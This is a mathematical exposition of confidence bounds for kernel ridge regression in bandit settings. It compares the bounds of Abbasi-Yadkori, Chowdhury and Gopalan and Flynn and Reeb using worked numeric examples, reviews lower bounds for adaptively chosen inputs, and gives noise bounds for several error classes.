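Each of these lengths is known or has a known limit. The length of k(x, ·) is s_t(x)/√λ. To see this, note that λA_t⁻¹k(x, ·) is the bias that ridge regression would have if the true function were k(x, ·) itself, namely k(x, ·) − Σᵢ hᵢk(x_i, ·), and its value at x is s_t(x)². The length of f* is at most B/√λ, because A_t is at least λI in every direction. The length of S_t is √Q_t, which the self-normalised inequality limits. Putting these together gives Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar:

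η_t(x) = s_t(x) [ B + (σ/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ) ].

Since Q_t does not involve x, the error bar holds at every input and sample size at once, so the user may pick x after looking at the data. Abbasi-Yadkori states the theorem for linear prediction in a Hilbert space and adds a remark on kernels. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (Durand, Maillard and Pineau, 2017) states it directly for kernel regression.

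### A bar from two measurements

This example uses the kernel k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')²/2), inputs 0 and 1, and outputs 0.5 and 0.8, with λ = 0.25, σ = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05. Since k(0, 1) = 0.607, the matrix K_t + λI has 1.25 on the diagonal and 0.607 off it. Its determinant is 1.195, and solving (K_t + λI)α = y gives the weights α = (0.117, 0.583).

The point x = 0.5 has similarity 0.882 to both inputs. The prediction there is 0.882 × (0.117 + 0.583) = 0.618, and the predictive width is √(1 − 0.839) = 0.401.

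The determinant in the bar is 1.195/0.25² = 19.1. It is also the product of one factor per data point, 1 + s²/λ, where s is the width at that point's input just before its measurement. The input 0 contributes 1 + 1/0.25 = 5 and the input 1 contributes 1 + 0.706/0.25 = 3.82, and 5 × 3.82 = 19.1. The determinant's logarithm is 2.95 and 2 ln 20 is 5.99, so the noise part of the multiplier is 0.2 × √(2.95 + 5.99) = 0.598. The whole multiplier is 1 + 0.598 = 1.598, and multiplying it by the width 0.401 gives a bar of 0.64.

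The interval runs from −0.02 to 1.26. Its upper end is uninformative because ‖f*‖ ≤ 1 already implies |f*| ≤ 1. Its lower end is slightly below zero, so the interval doesn't rule out a negative value halfway between the points where 0.5 and 0.8 were measured, even though the noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.1.

Suppose the true function is 0.9k(·, 1), which has norm 0.9. Its values at the inputs are 0.546 and 0.9, so the errors in the two outputs are −0.046 and −0.1. At x = 0.5 the function equals 0.794, and the prediction is too low by 0.176. Of this, 0.107 is bias and 0.069 is noise. The error bar allows 0.401 for bias and 0.240 for noise.

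The allowance for bias is larger than necessary. Before it was simplified to B·s_t(x), the bound on the noise-free error was B√(s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖²), which equals 0.219 here. Adding the same 0.240 for noise gives a valid bar of ±0.46. This version also holds for all inputs and sample sizes at once, but it is no longer a common multiplier times s_t(x).

At x = 3, far from both inputs, the prediction is 0.08, the width is 0.991 and the bar is ±1.58. The bar is vacuous because |f*| ≤ 1 was known before any measurement. The multiplier always exceeds B, so the bar is vacuous wherever s_t(x) is close to 1. To the right of the data, this happens from about x = 1.5 onwards.

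### The bars of Srinivas and colleagues and of Chowdhury and Gopalan

The theorem that began this line of work is by Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, which appeared at a conference in 2010. It sets λ = σ² and multiplies s_t(x) by

√( 2B² + 300 γ_{t+1} ln³((t + 1)/δ) ).

Here γ_t is the maximum information gain, the largest value of ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ) over all choices of t inputs in the domain. The theorem also assumes that no error exceeds σ in absolute value, which is stricter than assuming sub-Gaussian tails.

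Suppose the errors in the two-point example never exceed 0.1 and the domain has room for three inputs far apart. Then γ_3 is 6.9 and ln³(60) is 68.6, so the multiplier is about 378. With λ = 0.01, the width at x = 0.5 is 0.19, so the error bar is ±72 for a function that cannot exceed 1.

The large multiplier comes from the method of proof. Srinivas and colleagues track the squared error of μ_t from one step to the next, using a norm that grows with the data. They bound its random part with Freedman's inequality, which applies to a martingale when both its individual steps and its total variance have fixed caps. These caps hold only if the error bar was correct at all earlier steps, so the proof uses induction. It also divides δ among the steps. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) extends Freedman's inequality to variance caps that depend on past data, and uses the extension to derive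 a self-normalised bound that does not involve the dimension of the space.

Abbasi-Yadkori objects that the proof of Srinivas and colleagues covers only Gaussian noise, because one of its lemmas uses the Gaussian density. This objection does not seem to hold, because the lemma uses the density only to rewrite yᵀ(K_t + σ²I)⁻¹y as a sum of squared one-step prediction errors, and this identity is true for any outputs.

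Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the cubed logarithm. Their multiplier is

B + σ√( 2(γ_t + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

which is smaller than the one of Srinivas and colleagues by a factor of roughly (ln t)^(3/2), and they need only sub-Gaussian noise. It is close to Abbasi-Yadkori's multiplier with λ = 1. The main differences are that γ_t refers to the most informative inputs possible instead of the inputs actually measured, and that the extra 1 pays for the constant η on the diagonal of the kernel matrix. Their theorem sets λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the total number of rounds, so the user has to know T in advance.

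With T = 1,000, their bar in the two-point example is 0.44 ± 0.83. The determinant matters little, since ½ ln det(I + K_t/λ) is 0.64 for the actual inputs and at most 0.69 for any two inputs. Most of the extra width comes from λ ≈ 1, which shrinks the prediction heavily when the noise is as small as 0.1.

### Averaging over guesses of the outputs

Abbasi-Yadkori's derivation limits bias and noise separately and adds the two limits. Flynn and Reeb avoid the separation by changing what the supermartingale compares. Before each output y_i arrives, a forecaster who knows x_i and all earlier data makes a guess g_i. Consider the factor

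exp( [ (f*(x_i) − y_i)² − (g_i − y_i)² ] / (2σ²) ),

which exceeds 1 when the guess lands closer to the output than the true function value does. Since y_i = f*(x_i) + ε_i, the exponent equals

(g_i − f*(x_i))ε_i/σ² − (g_i − f*(x_i))²/(2σ²).

This is the exponent of the factor D_i from the proof of the self-normalised inequality, with (g_i − f*(x_i))/σ in place of g(x_i). Given the record, the factor's expected value is therefore at most 1, so no forecaster can beat the true function in expectation, and the product of the factors is a supermartingale.

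Flynn and Reeb again take a weighted average, this time over guesses (g_1, …, g_t) drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance cK_t, where the user fixes c > 0 in advance. A new input adds one more guess and leaves the distribution of the earlier guesses unchanged, so the averaged product is still a supermartingale. Averaging only over guesses at the measured inputs also avoids having to spread Gaussian weights over infinitely many directions.

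Ville's inequality now states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the averaged product stays below 1/δ for all t. Working out the Gaussian average and rearranging gives

Σᵢ (f*(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ R_t², where

R_t² = yᵀ(I + cK_t/σ²)⁻¹y + σ² ln det(I + cK_t/σ²) + 2σ² ln(1/δ).

R_t, which the user can compute from the data, is small when smooth guesses fit the outputs well on average. The true function must then fit the outputs well too. In the two-point example with c = σ²/λ = 0.04, R_t² ≈ 0.131 + 0.089 ≈ 0.221, so the distance between the true function's values at the two points and the outputs (0.5, 0.8) is at most 0.47.

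The confidence set contains every function that satisfies this inequality and has norm at most B. Each condition defines an ellipsoid in the RKHS. The ellipsoid from the inequality is unbounded in directions that the data do not constrain, and the norm condition bounds the set in those directions. Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar corresponds to a single ellipsoid centred at μ_t.

### The cone program and its dual

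The upper end of the error bar at x is the largest value f(x) among all functions in the confidence set, and the lower end is the smallest. The search again reduces to finitely many numbers. By the argument behind the representer theorem, the best f is a weighted sum of k(·, x_1), …, k(·, x_t) and k(·, x). With w for the t + 1 weights, the problem is to maximise f(x), which is linear in w, subject to

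‖K_{t,t+1}w − y‖ ≤ R_t and ‖Lw‖ ≤ B.

Here K_{t,t+1} is the kernel matrix with the column k_t(x) added, and LᵀL is the kernel matrix of all t + 1 points. Optimizing a linear objective with limits on the lengths of such vectors is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves. The number of operations grows like t³, and each new x requires solving a separate program.

The dual problem gives the same answer more cheaply. Pick any α > 0. A function that satisfies both conditions also satisfies their weighted sum,

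Σᵢ (f(x_i) − y_i)² + α‖f‖² ≤ R_t² + αB².

The left-hand side is the ridge objective with α as its regularisation constant. Its smallest value is αyᵀ(K_t + αI)⁻¹y, and it exceeds that value by exactly the squared length of f minus the ridge prediction, weighted by V_t + αI. The weighted sum therefore describes one ellipsoid, centred at the ridge prediction for α. Cauchy–Schwarz turns it into an upper limit for f(x):

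μ_α(x) + s_α(x) √( B² + R_t²/α − yᵀ(K_t + αI)⁻¹y ),

where μ_α and s_α are the prediction and the width with α in place of λ. Every α gives a valid limit. The smallest of these limits equals the solution of the cone program whenever some function satisfies both conditions with room to spare, which Flynn and Reeb describe as the usual case. A search over t + 1 weights has become a search over one number. Flynn and Reeb try five values of α and keep the best. A coarse grid may leave the bar slightly too wide, but it cannot make it invalid.

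In the two-point example, the exact interval at x = 0.5 runs from 0.19 to 1.00. Its lower end comes from α ≈ 0.11 and its upper end from letting α grow without limit. At x = 3 the exact interval runs from −0.87 to 0.96, which is only slightly narrower than the range from −1 to 1. The exact interval can never be wider than what B alone implies, because the norm condition is part of the confidence set.

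### The closed form

If the user sets α = λ and c = σ²/λ, the terms that contain the outputs cancel, since the first term of R_t² is then the smallest value of the ridge objective. What remains is

η_t(x) = s_t(x) √( B² + (σ²/λ)[ ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ] ).

The new bar has the same ingredients as Abbasi-Yadkori's, but his multiplier is the sum of B and the noise part, while the new one is the square root of the sum of their squares. The new bar is therefore always narrower at the same λ, and the gain is largest, about 29%, when the two parts are equal.

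Flynn and Reeb trace the difference to the triangle inequality, which Abbasi-Yadkori uses to split the error into bias and noise. The choice of centre for the averages also explains the difference. The proof of the self-normalised inequality in effect averages over guesses centred at the true function and does not involve B, so the bias has to be added as a separate term. Flynn and Reeb centre the guesses at zero, so the distance from zero to f*, which is at most B, enters the same inequality as the noise.

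For the two measurements, the multiplier falls from 1.598 to √(1 + 0.04 × 8.94) = 1.165. At x = 0.5 the bar is ±0.47, so the interval, 0.15 to 1.09, now excludes negative values. At x = 3 the bar is still vacuous at ±1.15. To the right of the data, the new bar is informative up to about x = 2.1, compared with 1.5 for the older one.

Both closed forms depend on λ, as these values for x = 0.5 show:

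| λ | Prediction | Abbasi-Yadkori | Flynn and Reeb, closed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.71 | ±0.92 | ±0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | ±0.60 | ±0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | ±0.64 | ±0.47 |
| 1 | 0.44 | ±0.81 | ±0.66 |

Increasing λ makes s_t(x) larger but shrinks the noise part, which has √λ in its denominator. As λ grows, the prediction approaches 0 and the bar approaches B. Setting λ = σ²/B² = 0.01, which matches the Bayesian model with prior variance B²k(x, x), gives the widest bars in the table.

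The guarantee requires λ to be fixed in advance, so a user cannot compute such a table and then report the narrowest bar. Durand and colleagues prove a version of Abbasi-Yadkori's bar that lets λ depend on the data. The user names a smallest value λ_* beforehand and may then set λ at each step from all the data so far, as long as it stays at or above λ_*. The determinant in the bar must use λ_* instead of λ. This works because Q_t shrinks as λ grows, so a limit on Q_t at λ_* covers every larger value. With λ_* = 0.1, the bar at λ = 0.25 widens only from ±0.64 to ±0.66. For noise that is close to Gaussian, Durand and colleagues use this freedom to tune λ to an estimate of σ made from the data, but the user must still supply B.

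### What narrower bars gain in a bandit problem

Flynn and Reeb tested the bars in simulated bandit problems. They built each reward function from 20 bumps with random centres in the three-dimensional unit cube and scaled it to have norm B = 10. In each of 1,000 rounds, the algorithm received 100 random points from the cube, chose the one with the highest upper confidence bound and observed its reward plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1. They scored each algorithm by its cumulative regret, the total reward it lost compared with always choosing the best available point. They ran all algorithms with δ = 0.01 and gave them the true kernel, B and σ.

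These are the average regrets over ten repetitions for the squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.5, which corresponds to a bandwidth γ of about 0.7:

| Error bar | Regret (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Flynn and Reeb, dual with five values of α | 32 ± 21 |
| Flynn and Reeb, closed form | 89 ± 6 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori | 137 ± 13 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 314 ± 111 |
| None (random choice) | 4,282 ± 1,015 |

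The algorithms choose points by the same rule, so the differences come from the error bars. A bar that is too wide makes a mediocre point seem like a possible best, so the algorithm spends rounds ruling it out. The closed form and Abbasi-Yadkori's bar use the same λ and hence the same predictions, so the drop from 137 to 89 comes only from putting both parts under one root. The further drop to 32 comes from choosing α separately for each point.

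The bars of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Chowdhury and Gopalan use very different regularisation, λ = 0.01 and λ = 1.002, and this can reverse their order. With length scale 0.2, where the reward function varies faster, regret was 1,433 with Chowdhury and Gopalan's bar and 1,518 with Abbasi-Yadkori's. With a rougher kernel at the same length scale, regret was 1,708 with Chowdhury and Gopalan's bar, 1,741 with the closed form of Flynn and Reeb, and 2,421 with Abbasi-Yadkori's bar. This does not contradict the proof that the closed form is always narrower, because the proof compares bars at equal λ. The dual method had the lowest regret in all six settings with three-dimensional inputs. In four dimensions with length scale 0.2, no algorithm did much better than random choice.

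Regret measures the quality of the choices, not how often f* fell outside the error bars. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the new bars are more useful, but their validity depends on the proof.

### Computing cost

Computing the bar directly requires inverting a t × t matrix, which takes on the order of t³ operations. When data arrive one at a time, the user can instead update the previous inverse in about t² operations. Each new point adds one term to the log determinant, ln(1 + s_t(x_{t+1})²/λ), which uses a width the algorithm has already computed.

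In the timing runs of Flynn and Reeb, their closed-form error bar took about as long per round as those of Abbasi-Yadkori and of Chowdhury and Gopalan. The dual method took a little under five times as long because it keeps a separate inverse for each of its five values of α. They stopped the cone program after 200 rounds because by then it took more than 15 seconds per round on a single computer, while every other method took less than 0.02 seconds. Over those 200 rounds the cone program had the lowest regret, and the dual method's was only slightly higher. Flynn and Reeb recommend the dual method for practical use.

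## How much wider the error bar must be when past results choose the inputs

The error bars of the previous section contain the term ln det(I + K_t/λ), which grows as data accumulate. It is there because the inputs may depend on past noise. If an experimenter fixes every input before the first output arrives, the textbook argument applies. For one input x named in advance, the bar is then

s_t(x) [ B + (σ/√λ) √(2 ln(2/δ)) ].

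Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar for adaptively chosen inputs contains √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)), with the log-determinant under the root instead of the amount of data.

Suppose f* is a weighted sum of ten known features, so the kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors. The experimenter measures each feature on its own 100 times. With λ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the root is 2.7 for fixed inputs. For adaptive inputs, the log determinant is 10 ln 101 ≈ 46, which makes the root 7.2. With 10,000 measurements per feature, the root is still 2.7 for fixed inputs but rises to 9.9 for adaptive inputs.

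Part of this gap exists because the adaptive bar gives a stronger guarantee, holding at all inputs and all sample sizes at once. But with fixed inputs, such coverage adds relatively little width. Dividing δ among 1,000 inputs raises the root only from 2.7 to 4.6. For typical kernels on a d-dimensional domain, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, say that covering every x adds a term of order d ln t under the root. The log determinant can grow much faster than d ln t.

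### How fast the information gain can grow

The log determinant is at most twice the maximum information gain γ_t, whose growth depends on how rough the functions in the RKHS may be. The squared exponential kernel admits only extremely smooth functions. The Matérn kernels, a common alternative, have a parameter ν that sets the smoothness, and their RKHS contains functions with roughly ν + d/2 derivatives. For inputs in a d-dimensional cube, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, prove that γ_t grows like

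- (t/λ)^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel, and
- L^(d+1)/(ln L)^d for the squared exponential kernel, where L is the logarithm of t/λ.

Both rates are exact up to constant factors.

The Matérn exponent comes from balancing two contributions to the effective dimension Σⱼ κⱼ/(κⱼ + λ), where the κⱼ are the eigenvalues of K_t. Given a grid of about M^d points in the cube, the kernel splits into a part that functions centred on the grid can reproduce and a remainder. The grid part has rank at most about M^d, however many data points there are, so it contributes at most about M^d. The remainder is at most of order M^(−2ν) at every input, so it contributes at most about (t/λ)M^(−2ν). The two contributions balance when M = (t/λ)^(1/(2ν+d)), and M^d is then the stated rate. Integrating the bound on the effective dimension over λ gives a bound on the log determinant. For the squared exponential kernel,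 the remainder falls faster than exponentially in M, so a grid with M of order ln t/ln ln t is enough.

Earlier upper bounds for these kernels assumed that their eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. Janz and colleagues know of no proof of this for either kernel, and they do not assume it in their own argument.

The growth of γ_t determines whether the bar still shrinks. As in the two-point example, the determinant is a product of factors 1 + s²/λ, where s is the width at an input just before its measurement. For constant λ, the average of these squared widths is therefore at most of order γ_t/t. With fixed inputs, the average bar at the measured inputs falls like √(γ_t/t). With adaptive inputs, the multiplier adds another factor of √γ_t, so the average bar is of order γ_t/√t and shrinks only if γ_t grows more slowly than √t. For a Matérn kernel, this requires ν > d/2.

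The following table shows what a hundredfold increase in data does to these average bars, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

| Kernel | Growth of γ_t | Adaptive inputs: new bar as share of old | Fixed inputs: new bar as share of old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | powers of ln t | 10% | 10% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 1 | t^(1/6) | 22% | 15% |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 3 | t^(3/8) | 56% | 24% |
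| Matérn, ν = 5/2, d = 6 | t^(6/11) | 123% | 35% |

In the last row, the adaptive guarantee gets worse on average as data arrive, but the bar can still shrink at particular inputs. If k(x, x) = 1 and the experimenter has taken m measurements at x, then s_t(x)² is at most λ/(λ + m). The bar at x therefore tends to zero whenever m grows faster than γ_t, which is possible because γ_t always grows more slowly than t.

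### Regularisation scaled to the kernel's smoothness

As long as the error bars are correct, the upper confidence limit at the input GP-UCB chooses is at least as high as the best possible reward, so the regret in one round is at most twice the error bar at that input. Summing over T rounds gives a regret bound of order γ_T√T. For a Matérn kernel with d = 3 and ν = 1, the bound grows as T^1.1, which is vacuous because regret can never grow faster than T.

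Whitehouse and colleagues obtained a useful bound by making λ larger for rougher kernels and longer runs. If we keep λ in the formula, the regret is at most of order

(B√λ + σ√γ_T) √(Tγ_T).

A direction in the RKHS adds much to γ_T only once the data there exceed λ, so raising λ lowers γ_T. It also increases shrinkage, which enters the error bar as the term B√λ. For a Matérn kernel, the γ_T and shrinkage terms balance at λ of order T^(d/(2ν+2d)), where γ_T has the same order as λ. The regret is then T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)) up to logarithmic factors, which grows more slowly than T for every smoothness and dimension. In the example with d = 3 and ν = 1, it is T^0.875. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this choice of λ lowers γ_T from about 4,000 to about 180.

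Setting λ requires knowing T in advance. Otherwise, the algorithm must restart with a doubled horizon each time it runs out of rounds. The original proof also relied on the unverified assumption about eigenfunctions. For Matérn kernels, the rates of Janz and colleagues give the needed bound on γ_T without that assumption.

More complicated algorithms reach T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)), or T^0.8 in the example, and no algorithm can have a lower exponent. Wang and Zhang (2023), in *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism*, prove that GP-UCB with such settings cannot match them. They build a reward function with a single small bump and consider the many other places where a bump of the same size could be. The upper limit at an empty place stays competitive until the algorithm has measured there often enough, and wide bars make this take longer. The resulting regret is at least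 of order

T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)) · L^(ν/(2ν+d)),

where L is now λ times the square of the multiplier. The proof needs the error bars to hold with a little room to spare. With the λ of Whitehouse and colleagues, L is of order T^(d/(2ν+2d)), and the exponent of T works out to exactly (ν+2d)/(2ν+2d). The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to logarithmic factors, and a cleverer analysis of the same settings cannot improve the rate. To reach the best possible rate with valid error bars, GP-UCB would need L to grow no faster than a power of ln T. For constant λ, this means that the multiplier must not grow like a power of T.

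### The open problem and a steered input

In 2021, Vakili and colleagues posed the open problem of how slowly the multiplier can grow while the error bar stays valid for adaptively chosen inputs. They expected that a term of order d ln t could replace √γ_t, which would have brought GP-UCB's regret bound close to the best possible one.

*A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* (Lattimore, 2023) shows that this is impossible in general when measurement is continuous. There, the outputs arrive as an unbroken stream of signal plus Brownian motion, and a stretch of length 1 is as informative as one ordinary measurement with noise of standard deviation 1.

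The unknown function is linear, f*(x) = ⟨θ, x⟩, with d + 1 coefficients. A fair coin decides whether θ is zero or equal to (1, φ), where the d entries of φ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/λ. A statistician who knows how θ is drawn sees every input and output and must estimate the first coefficient, which is 0 or 1.

Each input consists of a steered coordinate a and d other coordinates b. The values of b follow a schedule fixed in advance. The steering rule keeps an estimate φ̂ of φ, computed by ridge regression as if the first coefficient were 1, and sets

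a = −⟨φ̂, b⟩.

If θ = (1, φ), the statistician should expect an output of a + ⟨φ̂, b⟩ = 0, the same as if θ = 0. The two possibilities always lead to the same prediction, so the outputs give no evidence for one over the other. Lattimore proves that the odds remain exactly even throughout the run. The best estimate of the first coefficient is therefore always ½, which is wrong by ½ in either case.

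Meanwhile the predictive width for this coefficient keeps shrinking, because its formula counts every nonzero a as data. To measure the mismatch, divide the squared error by s²/λ, where s is that width. For inputs fixed in advance and noise of standard deviation 1, the expected ratio is of order one. In the steered design, the smallest expected ratio that any estimator can achieve is

(λ + Breg)/4, where Breg = Σⱼ [ ln(1 + κⱼ/λ) − κⱼ/(κⱼ + λ) ].

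Here κⱼ is the amount of data that the schedule of b collects in the j-th direction. Breg is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the data have moved the matrix V_t + λI from its starting value λI. It equals the schedule's log determinant minus the schedule's effective dimension.

With λ = 1, d = 10, t = 1,000 and the schedule spread evenly over the ten directions, each κⱼ is 100. Breg is then 10 × (4.62 − 0.99) ≈ 36.2, and the optimal ratio is about 9.3. The width formula implies a standard error of about 0.16 for the first coefficient, but every estimator has a typical error of at least 0.5.

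Ridge regression does worse than this when θ = 0. Lattimore shows that its expected ratio is then at least Breg²/(λ + Breg), which is about 35 in the example, so its typical error is at least 5.9 times s/√λ. The noise part of the adaptive bar at δ = 0.05 is about 7.5 times s/√λ, so the bar is only a little wider than the typical error.

The lower bound matches the self-normalised bound up to a constant when most of the log determinant comes from directions where κⱼ is at least comparable to λ. A direction where κⱼ is much smaller than λ adds about κⱼ/λ to the log determinant but only about (κⱼ/λ)²/2 to Breg, so the two can differ widely. The result also revealed a mistake in a 2017 theorem by Lattimore and Szepesvári, which implied that the extra term needed to cover all sample sizes grows as slowly as in the law of the iterated logarithm. In the example above, it grows like d ln(t/d).

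In an infinite-dimensional RKHS, the random θ of this construction would have infinite norm, so the result for all estimators does not apply directly. The result for ridge regression still applies because it takes θ = 0. Lattimore applies it to inputs (a, b) with the kernel aa' + Σₘ cos(mb)cos(mb')/m². The maximum information gain and the expected ratio for ridge regression both grow like √(t/λ) up to logarithmic factors, if λ grows no faster than t^(1/3). The multiplier must therefore grow roughly like √γ_t in this case, so a term of order ln t is not enough.

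### From continuous to discrete time

The odds stay exactly even only in continuous time. With separate measurements, the uncertainty in φ̂ makes each output slightly more variable if θ = (1, φ) than if θ = 0, so each output reveals a little about the coin. Lattimore did not prove that this information is harmless and relied on two simulations with θ = 0, λ = 1 and 1,000 runs each. In one, with d = 1 and 100,000 measurements, the estimates of the first coefficient clustered around 1 instead of 0. In the other, with the cosine kernel cut off at 50 terms and 1,000 measurements, the estimates also did not cluster around the true value.

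Hu and Simchi-Levi gave the proof for discrete time in November 2026, in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*. They also removed two limitations of Lattimore's earlier kernel result, which concerns a coefficient that is not the function's value at any input and allows a range for a that grows with t. Hu and Simchi-Levi bound the error at the input (1, 0), chosen before any data arrive, and keep a between −1 and 1.

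Their kernel is aa' plus a weighted sum of the terms cos(l(b − b')), with weights that fall like l^(−2r) for a smoothness r > ½. The maximum information gain then grows like (t/λ)^(1/(2r)). The true function is f*(a, b) = −Ba, and the noise is Gaussian. The design visits about t/20 equally spaced values of b in the same order 20 times. The steering rule knows f*, so it can subtract the true value from each output and read off the error. It sets the next a to a weighted sum of past errors, cut off at ±1. Once t is large enough, with probability at least 6/11, the prediction at (1, 0) is wrong by at least

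c · s_t(x) [ B + (σ/√λ) √γ_t ],

where the constant c > 0 depends only on r.

Abbasi-Yadkori's bar has the same form, so up to a constant factor it is the narrowest multiple of s_t(x) that holds for this kernel and every way of choosing inputs. The domain has two dimensions, so the term of order d ln t that Vakili and colleagues hoped for is impossible in general. Hu and Simchi-Levi show that a multiplier that depends on the data must also be this large with probability at least 6/11 − δ, if the interval is centred at the ridge prediction and valid at level δ.

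The kernel contains a linear part, and the steering acts on its coefficient. It remains open whether a Matérn or squared exponential kernel alone allows the same effect, and whether a discrete-time bound can cover every estimator for a kernel with a linear part. The steering rule also uses the true function to mislead the statistician, which an ordinary experiment would not do. Lattimore suspects that GP-UCB collects nearly the same data from run to run when its set of options never changes. If so, an analysis of the path GP-UCB actually takes might justify narrower error bars than any that are valid for every rule.

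### Narrower bars for weaker demands

One way around the lower bound is to restrict how the algorithm chooses inputs. In a batch method by Li and Scarlett that Vakili and colleagues describe, the learner discards its data at the start of each batch and uses fixed-input error bars within the batch. This works if the learner picks the inputs in a batch by their predictive width, because the width does not depend on the outputs, and so the inputs can be treated as fixed once the earlier batches are over. At the end of the batch, the learner drops every input whose upper limit is below another input's lower limit. Several algorithms of this type have regret of order √(Tγ_T) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible for squared exponential and Matérn kernels.

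Discarding data widens the error bar. If the learner in the ten-feature example keeps only the last 50 measurements of each feature, taken on a preset schedule, the widths grow by a factor of 1.41. For one x chosen in advance, the noise part of the fixed-input bar is then 1.41 × 2.7 ≈ 3.8 times the old width, compared with 7.2 for the adaptive bar on all the data. However, Lattimore notes that such modifications generally perform worse in practice than the simple algorithms.

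Data thinning avoids discarding measurements. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance σ², the learner can draw an artificial error Z from the same distribution for each output y and form two copies, y + Z and y − Z. The errors in the two copies are independent, and each has standard deviation 1.41σ. The learner uses one copy to choose inputs and the other to compute fixed-input bars. In the example this gives 3.8 widths again, but the method fails if the noise is only sub-Gaussian. Hu and Simchi-Levi report that Takeno and colleagues used data thinning in 2026 to bring an algorithm with upper confidence bounds close to the best possible regret.

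The user can also settle for coverage that is correct only in the limit, at one input and one sample size. *Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur, 2026) constructs such intervals for a bandit with a few options, such as medical treatments. In each round a person arrives whose features X are drawn independently from the same distribution. The reward of option i is f_i(⟨X, β_i⟩) plus noise, where the function f_i and the weights β_i are unknown. The algorithm usually picks the option that looks best and occasionally picks another at random, so the probability p of each choice is known. The regression weights each observation by 1/p, so the kinds of people who rarely receive an option count, on average, as much as they would if everyone had received it.

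The 95% interval for f_i(x) is the weighted ridge prediction plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the weighted squared residuals. The user doesn't need to supply B or σ, and the multiplier stays at 1.96 regardless of the run's length. However, the algorithm must keep exploring. The probability of a random choice can fall to zero, but it must do so more slowly than 1/t. The function f_i must also be somewhat smoother than a typical member of the RKHS, and λ must lie within a certain range. With steady exploration, λ/t must fall to zero so that the shrinkage disappears, but more slowly than t^(−1/4) so that the estimated standard error is reliable.

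Coverage appears unreliable in this window. Shrinkage can bias the prediction by order λ/t, which here exceeds t^(−1/4), while the standard error falls like t^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, at t = 10,000 the bias is above 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. Correct coverage requires the bias to be small relative to the standard error, but the conditions of Arya and colleagues only ensure that the bias eventually vanishes.

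## Noise that is heavy-tailed, correlated or merely bounded

The error bars in the previous sections assume that each noise term, given everything seen before it, has mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation σ. Real noise breaks this assumption in several ways. Wind-power forecasts occasionally have very large errors. A drifting sensor repeats much of its error from one reading to the next. The error in a rounded reading is bounded but has no useful probability distribution. Each case needs its own bound on how much the noise affects a prediction, so it helps to separate this effect from the error caused by gaps in the data.

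### Gaps in the data and noise in the data

The prediction error f*(x) − μ_t(x) is the error that would remain with noise-free measurements, minus the noise term Σᵢ hᵢε_i. By the reproducing property, the noise-free error is the inner product of f* with the function

r = k(·, x) − Σᵢ hᵢ k(·, x_i),

so it is at most B‖r‖. Multiplying out the square gives

‖r‖² = k(x,x) − 2k_t(x)ᵀh_t(x) + h_t(x)ᵀK_t h_t(x).

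The weights solve (K_t + λI)h_t(x) = k_t(x), so K_t h_t(x) equals k_t(x) − λh_t(x). Putting this into the last term leaves

‖r‖² = k(x,x) − k_t(x)ᵀh_t(x) − λ‖h_t(x)‖² = s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖².

The prediction error is therefore at most

B√( s_t(x)² − λ‖h_t(x)‖² ) + |Σᵢ hᵢε_i|.

No probability has entered yet, so this inequality holds for errors of any kind, and Teutsch and colleagues build all their theorems on it.

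If the errors were independent with variance λ, the noise term would have variance λ‖h_t(x)‖². The squared width s_t(x)² is thus the sum of a part due to gaps and a part due to noise. In the two-point example at x = 0.5, these parts are 0.048 and 0.113, which add up to 0.161. At x = 3, far from both measurements, they are 0.977 and 0.005. The prediction there is close to zero whatever the outputs were, so noise has little effect on it.

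Abbasi-Yadkori's error bar multiplies its noise allowance by the full width s_t(x), so the allowance is largest where noise can affect the prediction least. At x = 3, the allowance is 0.59. The error bar for a single input fixed in advance also contains the factor s_t(x), and its allowance is 0.54. The textbook bound on the weighted sum of the noise, σ‖h_t(x)‖√(2 ln(2/δ)), is 0.04.

### Four classes of noise

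For one input and one sample size, fixed in advance, the remaining task is to bound a weighted sum of errors with known weights. Teutsch and colleagues do this for four classes of independent, mean-zero errors. Write ℓ for ln(2/δ) and ‖h‖_∞ for the largest weight in absolute value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the noise term is then at most

- σ‖h‖√(2ℓ) for sub-Gaussian errors;
- τ‖h‖√(2ℓ) + (2/3)m‖h‖_∞ℓ for errors that never exceed m and have standard deviation at most τ;
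- the larger of ν‖h‖√(2ℓ) and 2α‖h‖_∞ℓ for sub-exponential errors;
- τ‖h‖/√δ for errors of which the user knows only that their standard deviation is at most τ.

A sub-exponential error need only satisfy the sub-Gaussian condition E[exp(γε)] ≤ exp(γ²ν²/2) for |γ| < 1/α, so its tails can decay as slowly as those of an exponential distribution. Some distributions that describe wind-power forecast errors are sub-exponential. Log-normal distributions, which economists use to model company sizes, have heavier tails and belong only to the last class.

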